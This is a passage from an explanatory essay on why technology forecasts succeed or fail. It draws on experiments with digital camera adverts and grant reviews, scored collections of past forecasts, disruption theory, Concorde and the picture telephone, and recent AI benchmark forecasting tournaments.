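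In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, described a pocket-sized "wallet PC" that would handle messages and schedules, store hundreds of photographs, find its owner's position by satellite and connect to a global network. Apple introduced the iPhone twelve years later. Quartz attributes Gates's success to his reasoning from the falling size and cost of processors, when portable computers were still heavy. He was less accurate on details, expecting future phones to look more or less like those of 1995 and mobile video to stay expensive for some time.

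Quartz concludes that the good forecasters understood the technology well enough to work out what it would make possible. That can't be the whole explanation, because Stoll and Metcalfe understood networks well. In about 1950, Baran himself left the company that was building the Univac computer, after he and his colleagues worked out that it might sell a dozen machines. Knowing the trend in hardware isn't enough either. In the early 1990s many people expected virtual-reality headsets to be common within a decade, but the headsets of the time were too heavy, crude and expensive. Gates knew the trend in processors, and he also listed things that people already carried and would be glad to combine.

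### Railways and horses

All these forecasts assumed that the new technology would either replace the old one or fail. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko questions that assumption in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. Supporters and opponents of the early railways both expected trains to replace horses, but the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905. Trains made long journeys cheap, so people sent more goods, and horses had to haul those goods to the station. Odlyzko sees the same pattern in communication and travel, which have grown together even though people have predicted for about two centuries that better communication would reduce travel.

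The paperless office is another example. *BusinessWeek* suggested in 1975 that computers would remove paper from offices within a decade, but offices used more paper through much of the 1990s because people printed their documents and e-mails. Similarly, the ARPANET, which AT&T's engineers had dismissed, ran over leased telecommunications lines and so added to demand for them.

Odlyzko says that new technologies "frequently" strengthen old ones, but his short essay gives only a few examples, with no count and no way to tell beforehand which technologies will do so. The effect can also be temporary. Baran wrote in 2002 that essentially all new communications networks used packets, and paper use in offices eventually fell. Cars and lorries replaced the horse, although trains had not.

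## Experiments on how people judge unfamiliar products and ideas

Elisha Gray's letters show that he judged the telephone by the standards of the telegraph, but they don't show what he would have thought of it if he had never worked on telegraphs. Experiments are better suited to this kind of question, and marketing researchers have run some using digital cameras.

### One camera, two adverts

Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001), in *What Is It?*, showed 128 American undergraduates two adverts for a digital camera called the DX-250. None of the 40 people in a pretest had ever used or seen a digital camera. Both adverts had the same picture and text about taking colour images and sending them from a computer, but one claimed that the DX-250 "Works Like A Camera!" and the other that it worked like a scanner. Each showed the familiar machine in a thought bubble.

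Every student saw both adverts for 45 seconds each, in random order. They marked on the floor plan of an imaginary electronics shop where they would look first for the DX-250, some after one advert and the rest after both. Then they picked which of three versions of a photograph of a flowering tree, at 100, 600 and 1,200 dots per inch, was closest to what they expected from the camera. Finally, they rated the camera and chose which of seven situations they would use it in.

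The results below include a second experiment, in which 83 undergraduates saw reworded adverts. Picture quality runs from 1 (the blurriest photograph) to 3 (the sharpest).

| | Experiment 1, marked plan after one advert | Experiment 1, after both | Experiment 2, after one | Experiment 2, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the camera department, camera advert first | 74% | 59% | 66% | 57% |
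| Went to the camera department, scanner advert first | 32% | 35% | 25% | 31% |
| Expected picture quality, students who chose cameras | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| Expected picture quality, students who chose computers | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.21 |

In experiment 1, the advert that students saw first strongly affected where they looked for the camera. The order still mattered after everyone had seen both adverts and so had the same information. If the adverts had worked simply by bringing cameras or scanners to mind, the more recent advert should have mattered more.

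Moreau and colleagues think people understand a new product by matching its parts to those of a familiar one and then carrying over whatever else they know about that product. Someone who hears that the DX-250 is like a film camera matches the button and the flash, then assumes that the button opens a shutter. The DX-250 then seems so much like a film camera that its similarities to a scanner are hard to see. The researchers also draw on an idea from studies of word learning, that people resist giving a second name to something they have already named.

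### When the old product flatters the new one

Students who looked for the DX-250 among the cameras expected sharper pictures than those who looked among the computers. The first group seems to have assumed that the DX-250 would take pictures like other cameras. Students who expected the sharpest pictures also liked the product more, so comparing a new technology with the old one doesn't always count against the new one.

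Walter Fallon of Kodak made a different sort of comparison in 1982, when he worked out how many pixels an electronic camera would need to match a frame of film. He was treating film as a rival, so the comparison drew attention to what the electronic camera lacked. The students were deciding what sort of thing the DX-250 was, and film's good reputation carried over to it. Comparing a new technology with the old one could therefore make forecasters too pessimistic if they treat the old one as a rival, or too optimistic if they use it to decide what sort of thing the new one is.

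The experiment is stronger evidence about where the students looked than about what they expected. Moreau and colleagues randomised the order of the adverts, but they report expected quality by the department students chose, not by the advert they saw first. People who already thought highly of new gadgets may have both chosen the camera department and expected good pictures. Even if the choice of department caused the whole difference in expectations, the effect would be modest. Among students who marked the plan after one advert, putting the camera advert first moved about 42% of them to the camera department, where expectations were 0.45 higher. That would raise the average expectation by about 0.19 on a scale from 1 to 3. The department also had only a weak direct link with how much students liked the camera, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

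Picture quality was also a measure people already used for film. The researchers did not ask how quickly students expected to send a picture to a friend in another city. The scanner advert linked the product with computers, so it might have raised students' expectations of speed.

In experiment 2, the researchers tried to limit what people carried over from each familiar product. One advert explained that you take pictures with the DX-250 as you would with a camera, and the other that you process them as you would with a scanner. Students who marked the plan after one advert still mostly followed that advert. But by the time they picked a photograph, they had seen the other advert too, and the two departments' expectations were almost the same (1.55 and 1.50), whereas in experiment 1 those expectations had stayed well apart.

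This suggests that people are freer to use a second comparison when the first is precise. If so, forecasters would have a reason to specify how a new technology resembles the old one. But the evidence is mixed. Students who marked the plan after both adverts showed the widest gap in expectations of any group. The order of the adverts had no statistically significant effect on where they looked, but the gap of 26 percentage points was slightly wider than the significant 24-point gap in experiment 1. The second experiment had only 83 students, so it was more likely to miss a real effect.

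### Knowing the old product well

Unlike Gray, who was an expert on telegraphs, these students were not experts. In another paper that year, *Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products*, the same three researchers reported two experiments comparing experts on the old product with novices. For *continuous* innovations, meaning new products that build on existing ones, the experts reported understanding the product better, saw greater net benefits and liked it more.

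Expertise in an old technology can make people keener on a new one, as long as the new one extends what they know. Moreau, Lehmann and Markman call the relationship between expertise and adoption "relatively complex", and a forecaster should not expect expertise to have the same effect when a product breaks with the old technology, as the telephone arguably did. Experts' preference for products that extend what they know may be sensible, since they can see what an improvement is worth, but it could still be a poor guide to what everyone else will buy.

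People who know a lot may also pay less attention to new information. *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* (Wood and Lynch, 2002) reports three studies in which people with more prior knowledge learned less about a new product than people with less. They were capable of learning more, but they did not attend closely to the new information when they first saw it. The researchers ruled out the possibility that these people took the information in and then misremembered it. In two of the studies, the researchers controlled how much people knew beforehand, so the result cannot just reflect the sort of person who becomes an expert.

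This kind of inattention would be more likely to cause a wrong-rate error than a wrong-measure error. An engineer who stopped reading about a rival technology five years ago may have an excellent measure but an out-of-date figure. Reading the latest specifications would help that engineer more than choosing a better measure.

### Grant reviewers and novel proposals

Scientists who review grant proposals come closer to forecasting, because they must judge what an unfinished idea will lead to. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition asked for research ideas on endocrine disease and offered $2,500 to each of the top 12. It drew 150 proposals, averaging about six pages.

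The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the university and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. Only some of them had published on endocrine disease. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, and they scored each one from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on care, patients or research.

The researchers measured how new each idea was using the standard list of subject terms that librarians use to index medical papers. A professional librarian gave each proposal about 12 terms on average, and 12 terms make 66 pairs. The researchers ranked the proposals by the share of their pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. They used the same terms to measure how close each proposal was to a reviewer's own publications.

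The main analysis, which fitted a straight line, estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, with other characteristics held constant. The straight line is a poor summary, because scores rose with novelty at first and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Reviewers seem to have preferred moderately new ideas to very new ones.

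The evidence for a novelty penalty is less secure than it looks. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who reviewed a proposal but not how novel it was, so they adjusted for differences such as the author's publication record, the topic and the number of figures. Without any adjustment, the penalty falls to 0.25 points and is not statistically significant. They reply that adding more controls generally made the penalty larger, which gives some reassurance that it does not simply reflect an unmeasured flaw common to novel proposals.

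But the necessary information was available for only 689 reviewer-proposal pairs. Each proposal had about 14 reviewers, so those pairs cover only about 50 proposals. If the most novel fifth of them drove the result, it may depend on about ten proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge very new ideas by applying their existing knowledge beyond the area where it works. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that very novel proposals really do turn out worse on average. Nobody knew which proposals deserved high scores, so the experiment can't show that the reviewers were wrong. It also doesn't show that they used an old measure, since likely impact is a sensible thing to ask about any proposal.

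The result about expertise is firmer because it comes from the random assignment and all 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with a difference of about one point out of ten between the closest and most distant reviewers. Reviewers who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had.

There was little evidence that the experts were protecting their own territory. The penalty grew steadily with closeness to their own field instead of jumping for direct rivals, and it did not differ detectably by seniority or sex. Boudreau and colleagues think the experts noticed more faults in work closer to their own.

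The researchers found no significant tendency for the closest experts to be especially hard on novel proposals, as would be expected if knowledge of a field blinds people to departures from it. This counts against the popular view that experts dismiss new ideas out of loyalty to old ones, at least among these reviewers, who were all distinguished medical scientists. The study did not include lay people for comparison.

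Li's 2015 study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which Boudreau and colleagues discuss, found the opposite effect on leniency. Proposals that cited committee members were more likely to win funding. The committees' decisions on those proposals also matched a later citation-based measure of quality more closely. Committee members knew who the applicants were and discussed proposals together, so both results may be right. Li's study also suggests that being close to a subject can improve judgement even when it makes people more lenient.

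### From a rating to a forecast

Unlike a student with 45 seconds to look at an advert, a forecaster such as Vincent Barabba, who made a large study for Kodak, can look up prices, interview buyers and revise the estimate. This might remove the effect of a first impression, or strengthen it if the first impression determines which figures the forecaster collects.

A rating also differs from a forecast. People can like a camera without expecting many others to buy one, and a reviewer's score doesn't include a date by which the research should pay off. A single score doesn't show whether a reviewer considered a risky idea's potential. If a proposal has a 10 percent chance of transforming a field and a 90 percent chance of producing nothing, a reviewer who gives it 4 out of 10 might have noticed the chance of success and discounted it, or missed it completely. In the grant experiment, reviewers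 disagreed no more about highly novel proposals than about ordinary ones, and Boudreau and colleagues wonder whether reviewers can see such potential at all.

A closer test would give experienced forecasters the documents that were available when an old technology was new, vary at random what they compare it with, and ask them to predict how many people would own it ten years later. Researchers could then score the predictions against actual ownership. The technology would have to be obscure, because anyone who recognised the digital camera, for example, would already know what happened.

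### Guessing what an AI system can do

Researchers can check people's expectations of an AI system straight away by running it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) used a statistical method from educational testing to work out what people believed about their own abilities, other people's and an AI's. People tended to overestimate the AI compared with themselves. They also expected an AI that was good at one kind of task to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

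For many human skills, it is fair to assume that someone who can do a harder task can also do an easier one. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can nearly always do long division. But an AI system may be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find easier.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model's answers affects people's decisions about when to use it. They collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people seeing a model get something right or wrong and then guessing where else it would succeed. More capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

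An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 questions, a weak model can answer 60 and a strong one 80. The weak model makes visible mistakes, so people trust it with only 20 questions, and it gets 19 right. The strong model's successes are so convincing that people overrate it and give it 60 questions, of which it gets 51 right. If a right answer gains one point and a mistake loses ten, the weak model scores 19 − 10 = 9 and the strong one 51 − 90 = −39.

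This resembles the digital camera result, in which a familiar comparison raised expectations, but it doesn't prove that people were comparing the AI with a person, since they might generalise in the same way about any complicated machine. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) comes closer to showing this by asking people to predict choices. People tended to assume that a generative AI would choose as they would, and an additional experiment with 300 people found that they made the same assumption about other people to a similar degree. Their predictions about people were substantially more accurate, however, so the assumption seems to work less well for AI.

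All three studies cover people's judgments of current systems, not their forecasts of the next one. Still, someone who misjudges today's system starts any forecast from a wrong assumption. These mistakes may also be fairly easy to anticipate, because Vafa and colleagues found that people generalise consistently enough for software to predict how.

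## Counting the misses across many forecasts and technologies

The experiments with digital cameras and grant proposals show how comparisons and expertise can shift people's judgement, but not how often forecasters have been wrong about real technologies or whether they were usually too gloomy. Famous stories can't show that either, because people choose which ones to retell after they know how things turned out.

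### Four kinds of forecast

Suppose experts either promote a new technology or dismiss it, and the technology then succeeds or fails. That gives four combinations:

| | The technology succeeded | The technology failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts dismissed it** | Famous: Orton on the telephone | Forgotten: sceptics who were right |
| **Experts promoted it** | Taken for granted: a 1967 forecast that businesses everywhere would use computers | Sometimes remembered: electricity "too cheap to meter" |

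Hindsight selection mostly affects the top row. People remember forecasts that wrongly promoted a technology a little better than forecasts that correctly dismissed one. For example, a Quartz list of bad predictions includes the 1954 forecast by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter.

Counting only wrong dismissals can be misleading. In an invented example, 20 of 100 new technologies succeed. Experts promote 30 of the 100, including 15 of the successes, and dismiss the other 70. Someone who collects wrong dismissals will find five. But the experts were right about the other 65 technologies they dismissed and wrong about 15 of the 30 they promoted, so they made three times as many optimistic errors as pessimistic ones.

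Blaming the old technology's measure raises the same problem. Even if the experts made all five wrong dismissals by scoring the new technology on the old one's tasks, they may have made the 65 correct dismissals the same way. In that case the measure worked well overall, and giving it up might have caused more errors than it prevented.

Rosenberg openly chose his cases this way. He wrote that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail, but that he wanted to explain why people misjudge the ones that succeed, so he picked his anecdotes from the most important innovations of the twentieth century. That suited his purpose, but it leaves out the right-hand column of the table.

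The book chapter *The Perils of Prediction* argues that predictions that wrongly promoted a technology are more common and more influential than excessively timid ones. It supports this with examples, such as Marie Curie's 1904 prediction that radiation would prolong life, but doesn't count the predictions of each kind. Its list of timid predictions includes the untraced Western Union memo about the telephone.

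### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

A fairer method is to collect recorded forecasts and check all of them. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

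If people habitually dismissed new technologies, we would expect predictions of no change to have been less accurate than predictions of change, but Wise found no significant difference. He also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technical changes themselves, which fits the idea that forecasters often miss how a technology will be used.

Steven Schnaars surveyed dozens of forecasting studies for his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, drawing on sources that included *Business Week*, the *Wall Street Journal* and corporate reports. Only about 20 percent of the forecasts proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. Many were business forecasts with dates and dollar figures, so a forecast could count as a miss even if the product worked well. One forecast from 1972 was that Goodyear's moving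 pavements would grow into a $6 billion business in the 1980s. The share might be higher if someone scored the same forecasts now, because Schnaars counted picture telephones as a failure and most people now carry a phone that can make video calls.

Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) scored a famous list of forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Eight judges independently rated them from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

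Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave some of their best ratings to satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant they expected about that many to come true, in which case they were very overconfident. But nobody polled other experts in 1967, so it is hard to say whether anyone else would have done better.

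In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Their project covered about 300 technology forecasts. Of those that looked up to ten years ahead, 38 or 39 percent succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those that looked further.

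Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which covers technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Mullins could check 435 forecasts from 16 documents, and 152 (35 percent) succeeded. The technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, with 47 successes out of 128.

The highest score comes from military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) takes 81 forecasts for 2020 from the work of five sets of authors, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 for false to 1 for true, with fractions for partial successes, and the average was 0.76.

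### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the gap between 14 percent and 0.76 probably comes from the different rules for counting a forecast as right. For example, a forecast made in 1995 might have said that armies would have a robotic scout vehicle in 2020. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, the vehicle has to arrive between the middle of 2012 and the middle of 2027. Kott and Perconti's rule requires only that by 2020 some country has successfully tested a finished system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. If the vehicle arrived in 2005, only Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right.

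Kott and Perconti's rule also deliberately ignores adoption, because armies often buy a new weapon only when a war makes it necessary. They left out forecasts too vague to check and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". Their score shows that forecasters were good at naming what engineers would be able to build, which is easier than predicting how many people would buy it.

Three of the studies found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about most other technologies. Albright's judges considered about 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication accurate, and no more than half in any other field. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. The forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed had an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that collect or process information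 and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

Albright suggests that by 1967 people could already see computers getting steadily cheaper and more capable, so they had a trend to extend. Mullins's figures also suggest that having a trend helps forecasters. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those that relied on expert opinion. However, all the expert forecasts came from one rather odd RAND report of 1964. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although they had had the bazooka since 1942.

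If Albright is right, forecasters did best when they had a relevant measure that was improving steadily. That is a reason to expect them to misjudge the rate of progress when it is uneven, but we can learn little from it about whether they choose the wrong measure.

### Optimists and pessimists

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Mullins found the same for long-term forecasts. These findings seem to contradict Schnaars, who thought most forecasts of growing markets were much too optimistic, with computers as the major exception.

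The two findings are compatible, because we can compare a forecast date with the actual date only if the event has happened. A forecaster who predicted human hibernation by 2000 was too optimistic, but a comparison of early and late dates leaves that error out. If we count such forecasts as optimistic errors, optimism is the more common fault in these collections.

But the collections also lean that way. A list of innovations that are "very likely" by 2000 contains no dismissals, and it can't include a technology that nobody thought of. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than the vagueness of their forecasts, and they say that failing to predict a technology is as serious as predicting one that never arrives. Marconi's failure to foresee broadcasting would appear in such a list only if he had written down that it would never happen.

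Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, avoided part of this problem by reading what people published about one technology over about twenty years. That let them include both the dismissals of the 1940s and the high hopes of the 1950s, which would have looked foolish if sales had not soared. But the technology succeeded, so the study cannot show how often sceptics were right.

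None of these studies seems to have recorded whether forecasters judged the new technology by the old one's measures. Mullins coded six attributes of each forecast, such as its method, subject and length, and Kott and Perconti sorted theirs by military purpose. Coding the measures used would be difficult, because many forecasts are a single sentence without reasons. One of Kott and Perconti's is, in full, "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Researchers can score its accuracy, but they can't tell what its author compared the munition with.

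### Newcomers that start out worse

Research on disruption comes closer to testing the measure itself. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) studied 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting, computer monitors and data storage. They included every major technology in each market, not just the famous successes. Danneels had found that Christensen's work lacked this coverage.

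For each market they identified the measure that mattered most to mainstream buyers, such as resolution for monitors. This is an incumbent measure in all but name. A newcomer makes a *lower attack* if it is worse than the best existing technology on that measure when it enters, and an *upper attack* if it is better. Sood and Tellis then defined three kinds of disruption:

- In *technology disruption*, the newcomer overtakes the old technology on the main measure.
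- In *firm disruption*, a company selling the newcomer gains a larger market share than the biggest company selling the leading technology.
- In *demand disruption*, products that use the newcomer outsell those that use the old technology.

New companies with a technology that started out worse caused only 8 percent of the technology disruptions and 25 percent of the firm disruptions. In the published version, Sood and Tellis (2011) add that starting out worse significantly reduced the hazard of disruption, which is the chance of disruption in a given year if it has not happened already. Technologies that started out worse were no cheaper than the old ones, and established firms introduced them as often as new firms did.

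A newcomer that scores badly on the old technology's measure seems less likely to win, so a low score is useful evidence. The result for technology disruption follows partly from the definition, since a newcomer that starts behind on a measure has further to go before it leads. The result for firms is more persuasive because it depends on sales. But a forecaster who had ruled out every newcomer that started worse would have missed at least a quarter of the changes in market leadership.

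Almost every new technology had a new strength, so having one did not distinguish the winners. Among monitors, LCDs were compact, plasma screens were large and OLED screens used little power. Performance also did not usually improve smoothly. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, then regained it after a large improvement almost 20 years later. Someone who extended the trend from the years of stagnation would have used the right measure but predicted the wrong rate of improvement.

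Christensen later argued that no innovation is disruptive in itself, which is an answer to tests of this kind. Sood and Tellis sorted technologies by their scientific principle, so they counted all LED lamps as one technology, whether a company sold them cheaply to new customers or at a high price to existing ones. Their results are therefore more useful for forecasting a technology than for judging Christensen's later theory.

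### The theory's own examples

Andrew King, whose work on disk-drive makers Danneels cited against Christensen, went on to test the cases in Christensen's books. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of them. They wanted to know whether four parts of the theory held in each case:

1. The established firms were improving their products along the usual lines.
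2. Those improvements had gone beyond what customers needed.
3. The firms were capable of responding to the newcomer.
4. The firms floundered because of it.

All four held in only seven cases, or 9 percent.

Requiring all four parts to hold is a demanding test. If each part held in 55 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 9 percent. The theory could therefore have been partly right in many of the other 70 cases. Still, Christensen had chosen these cases to illustrate the theory, so they should fit it unusually well.

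Deloitte's distinction between building a theory and testing it is no defence here, because King and Baatartogtokh were testing the theory. Christensen and his colleagues also complained in 2018 that people call any new threat disruptive and rarely use the theory's concepts. That complaint is a good reply to loose talk about disruption, but a weaker one to a study of Christensen's own examples. King and Baatartogtokh still thought stories of disruption were useful as warnings.

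### Christensen and the iPhone

In June 2007, the month the iPhone went on sale, Christensen told *Business Week* that his theory predicted Apple would not succeed with it. He saw the iPhone as a sustaining innovation, a better phone than Nokia's. He expected established phone makers to be strongly motivated to beat it, and in his data established firms usually won such contests.

Clayton Christensen thought the iPhone scored well on a phone's measures, and he expected it to fail partly for that reason. In 2012 he told *The New Yorker* he had missed that the iPhone was disrupting the laptop. It was less capable than a laptop for using the internet, but it fitted in a pocket. His theory describes this pattern, but he didn't see it because he had classed the product as a phone.

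Christensen could have compared the iPhone with computers at the time, since Apple had introduced it as a music player, a phone and an internet device in one. But Apple did not open its App Store until July 2008, so he would have had to guess much of what later made the phone a substitute for a computer. His mistake was mainly a missed-use error, which led him to pick the wrong incumbent.

His correction also offers limited reassurance, because once a product has succeeded, someone can usually find an older product that it started out worse than and later beat. To use the theory in advance, a forecaster has to know which older product to compare the new one with, and in 2007 the theory's own author chose the wrong one.

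### When a good score misleads

A new technology can also do very well on the old technology's measure and still fail. Greater speed had been one of the main attractions of each new generation of airliners. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, cruised at about 1,350 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of an ordinary jet. Airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes in the 1960s, but only the British and French national airlines bought it, and 14 aircraft entered service.

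Ranking aircraft by seat-miles per hour (a seat-mile is one seat carried one mile) instead of by speed puts the Boeing 747 ahead of Concorde. Concorde carried about 100 passengers, so it produced about 135,000 seat-miles in an hour at full speed. The 747, which entered service in 1970, had about 360 seats and flew at about 560 miles per hour, so it produced about 200,000, or roughly 50% more. It also burned far less fuel per passenger. Concorde's sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land.

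Airlines already calculated costs per seat-mile in the 1960s, so anyone forecasting Concorde's sales could have used a better measure than speed. It is less clear that the governments that paid for Concorde judged it by the wrong measure. They also wanted prestige and an aircraft industry, so their spending doesn't prove they expected a profit.

Sood and Tellis found that incandescent lamps kept outselling other kinds of lamp that had surpassed them in performance.

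AT&T's picture telephone, which it offered from 1964, did everything an ordinary telephone did and also showed the other person. In *Megamistakes*, Schnaars describes a 1969 study for AT&T by the Institute for the Future, which later forecast home information services very well. The study forecast three million picture telephones in the United States by 1985, but very few customers wanted one. Schnaars thinks the forecasters went wrong by comparing it with business travel, which is expensive, while customers compared it with the telephone on their desk, which was cheap and good enough. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* points out that AT&T also wildly underestimated the demand for mobile phones, so a single company can overestimate one technology and underestimate another.

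### Friction

Roy Amara, who worked at the Institute for the Future, gave his name to the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column in the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, attributes the short-run error to what economists call friction. Designers see that a product works, but their customers are organisations with budgets, purchasing rules, older equipment and staff used to doing things another way. Forecasters who think only about the technology expect people to adopt it sooner than they do.

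Digital music is one of the column's examples. The MP3 format made music files small enough to send over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. But there were no suitable licences or ways to pay, and the music industry spent years in court. Another example is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they bought the software because it marked cavities in colour, which helped them persuade reluctant patients to have a filling. A sales forecast based only on the software's accuracy would have left out their reason for buying it.

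According to the column, the long-run error comes from the same narrow focus. Firms eventually overcome the friction and then combine the technology with other changes in ways nobody planned, as the music business did with subscriptions, smartphones and streaming.

Friction may explain some overly optimistic adoption forecasts, but not every delay comes from it. Schnaars writes that in 1968 fax machine makers expected a boom like the office copier's, and one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. The machines were expensive and could send only about ten sheets a day. Nearly 300,000 were sold in 1987, after they had become cheaper and faster. Customers had good reason to wait, and the forecasters mainly misjudged how quickly the machine would improve.

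The column also gives no count, and existing counts give the law limited support. If people underestimate the long run, long-term forecasts should tend to put events too late, but Mullins found that they were as likely to be too early. However, the law is about the size of a technology's effects, and the date of the first satellite broadcast to a home is weak evidence of how much television changed afterwards. Wise did study effects and found that people predicted them less accurately than they predicted the technology, but that result doesn't show whether they guessed too high or too low.

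## AI forecasts scored against results

AI forecasts are much easier to check than early doubts about the telephone. Since 2016, researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have put dates and numbers on what AI will do, and enough of those dates have passed for others to compare the forecasts with the results.

The record allows a rough test of the popular explanation that forecasters go wrong by relying on the wrong measure. If that is right, they should predict benchmark scores fairly well and then be surprised by what the systems do in the world. If they instead misjudge the rate of progress, they should miss the scores themselves. The test is more likely to find errors about the rate, because contest organisers choose the benchmark before asking for forecasts, which leaves forecasters no chance to pick a bad measure.

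### Contests in 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted the best scores a year ahead on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH contains problems from high-school maths competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the best model scored about 7 percent on MATH when the benchmark came out in January 2021. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and thought anything over 20 extremely unlikely, but the result was 50. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44 percent to 57, and the result was 68.

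The contestants had some expert support for their caution. The researchers who made MATH had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got bigger, and Steinhardt's own guess was lower than the contestants'. In *AI Forecasting*, Steinhardt recalls that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress, so he decided to register his own forecasts. His predictions for mid-2023 were much better. The actual scores fell near the middle of his forecast range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

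A larger contest followed in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 *superforecasters*, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They worked in teams for four months and stopped on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute has since scored the 38 questions (out of 172) that have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what then happened in AI:

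| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving 10 percent to something that happens is not a blunder in itself, since a good forecaster should see such events one time in ten. Here four out of four went the same way. But they weren't really four separate surprises, because rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The experts' column may also rest on few people. Only five AI specialists answered one of the tournament's longer-range AI questions and nine answered another, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

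These look like errors about the rate of progress, and the forecasters' reasons support that reading, since they concern speed and not whether AI should be compared with people. The tournament required teams to explain their forecasts, and Hadshar summarises what they wrote about when advanced AI would arrive. Those who expected a long wait argued that scaling laws, the regular improvements researchers had seen as models and their training data grew, might fail. Some also thought that people impressed by recent progress were giving the last few years too much weight.

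The participants also misjudged how much money companies would invest. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. That question is still open, but OpenAI and Anthropic had $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026, so a figure that low is very hard to believe.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't timid about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, neither the typical participant nor the group's median beat a formula that continued the current trend. Many questions were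 about things that change slowly, which helped the formula.

### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, when 352 of them gave dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The writer Scott Alexander checked those dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The researchers had correctly forecast 2023 for the history essay.

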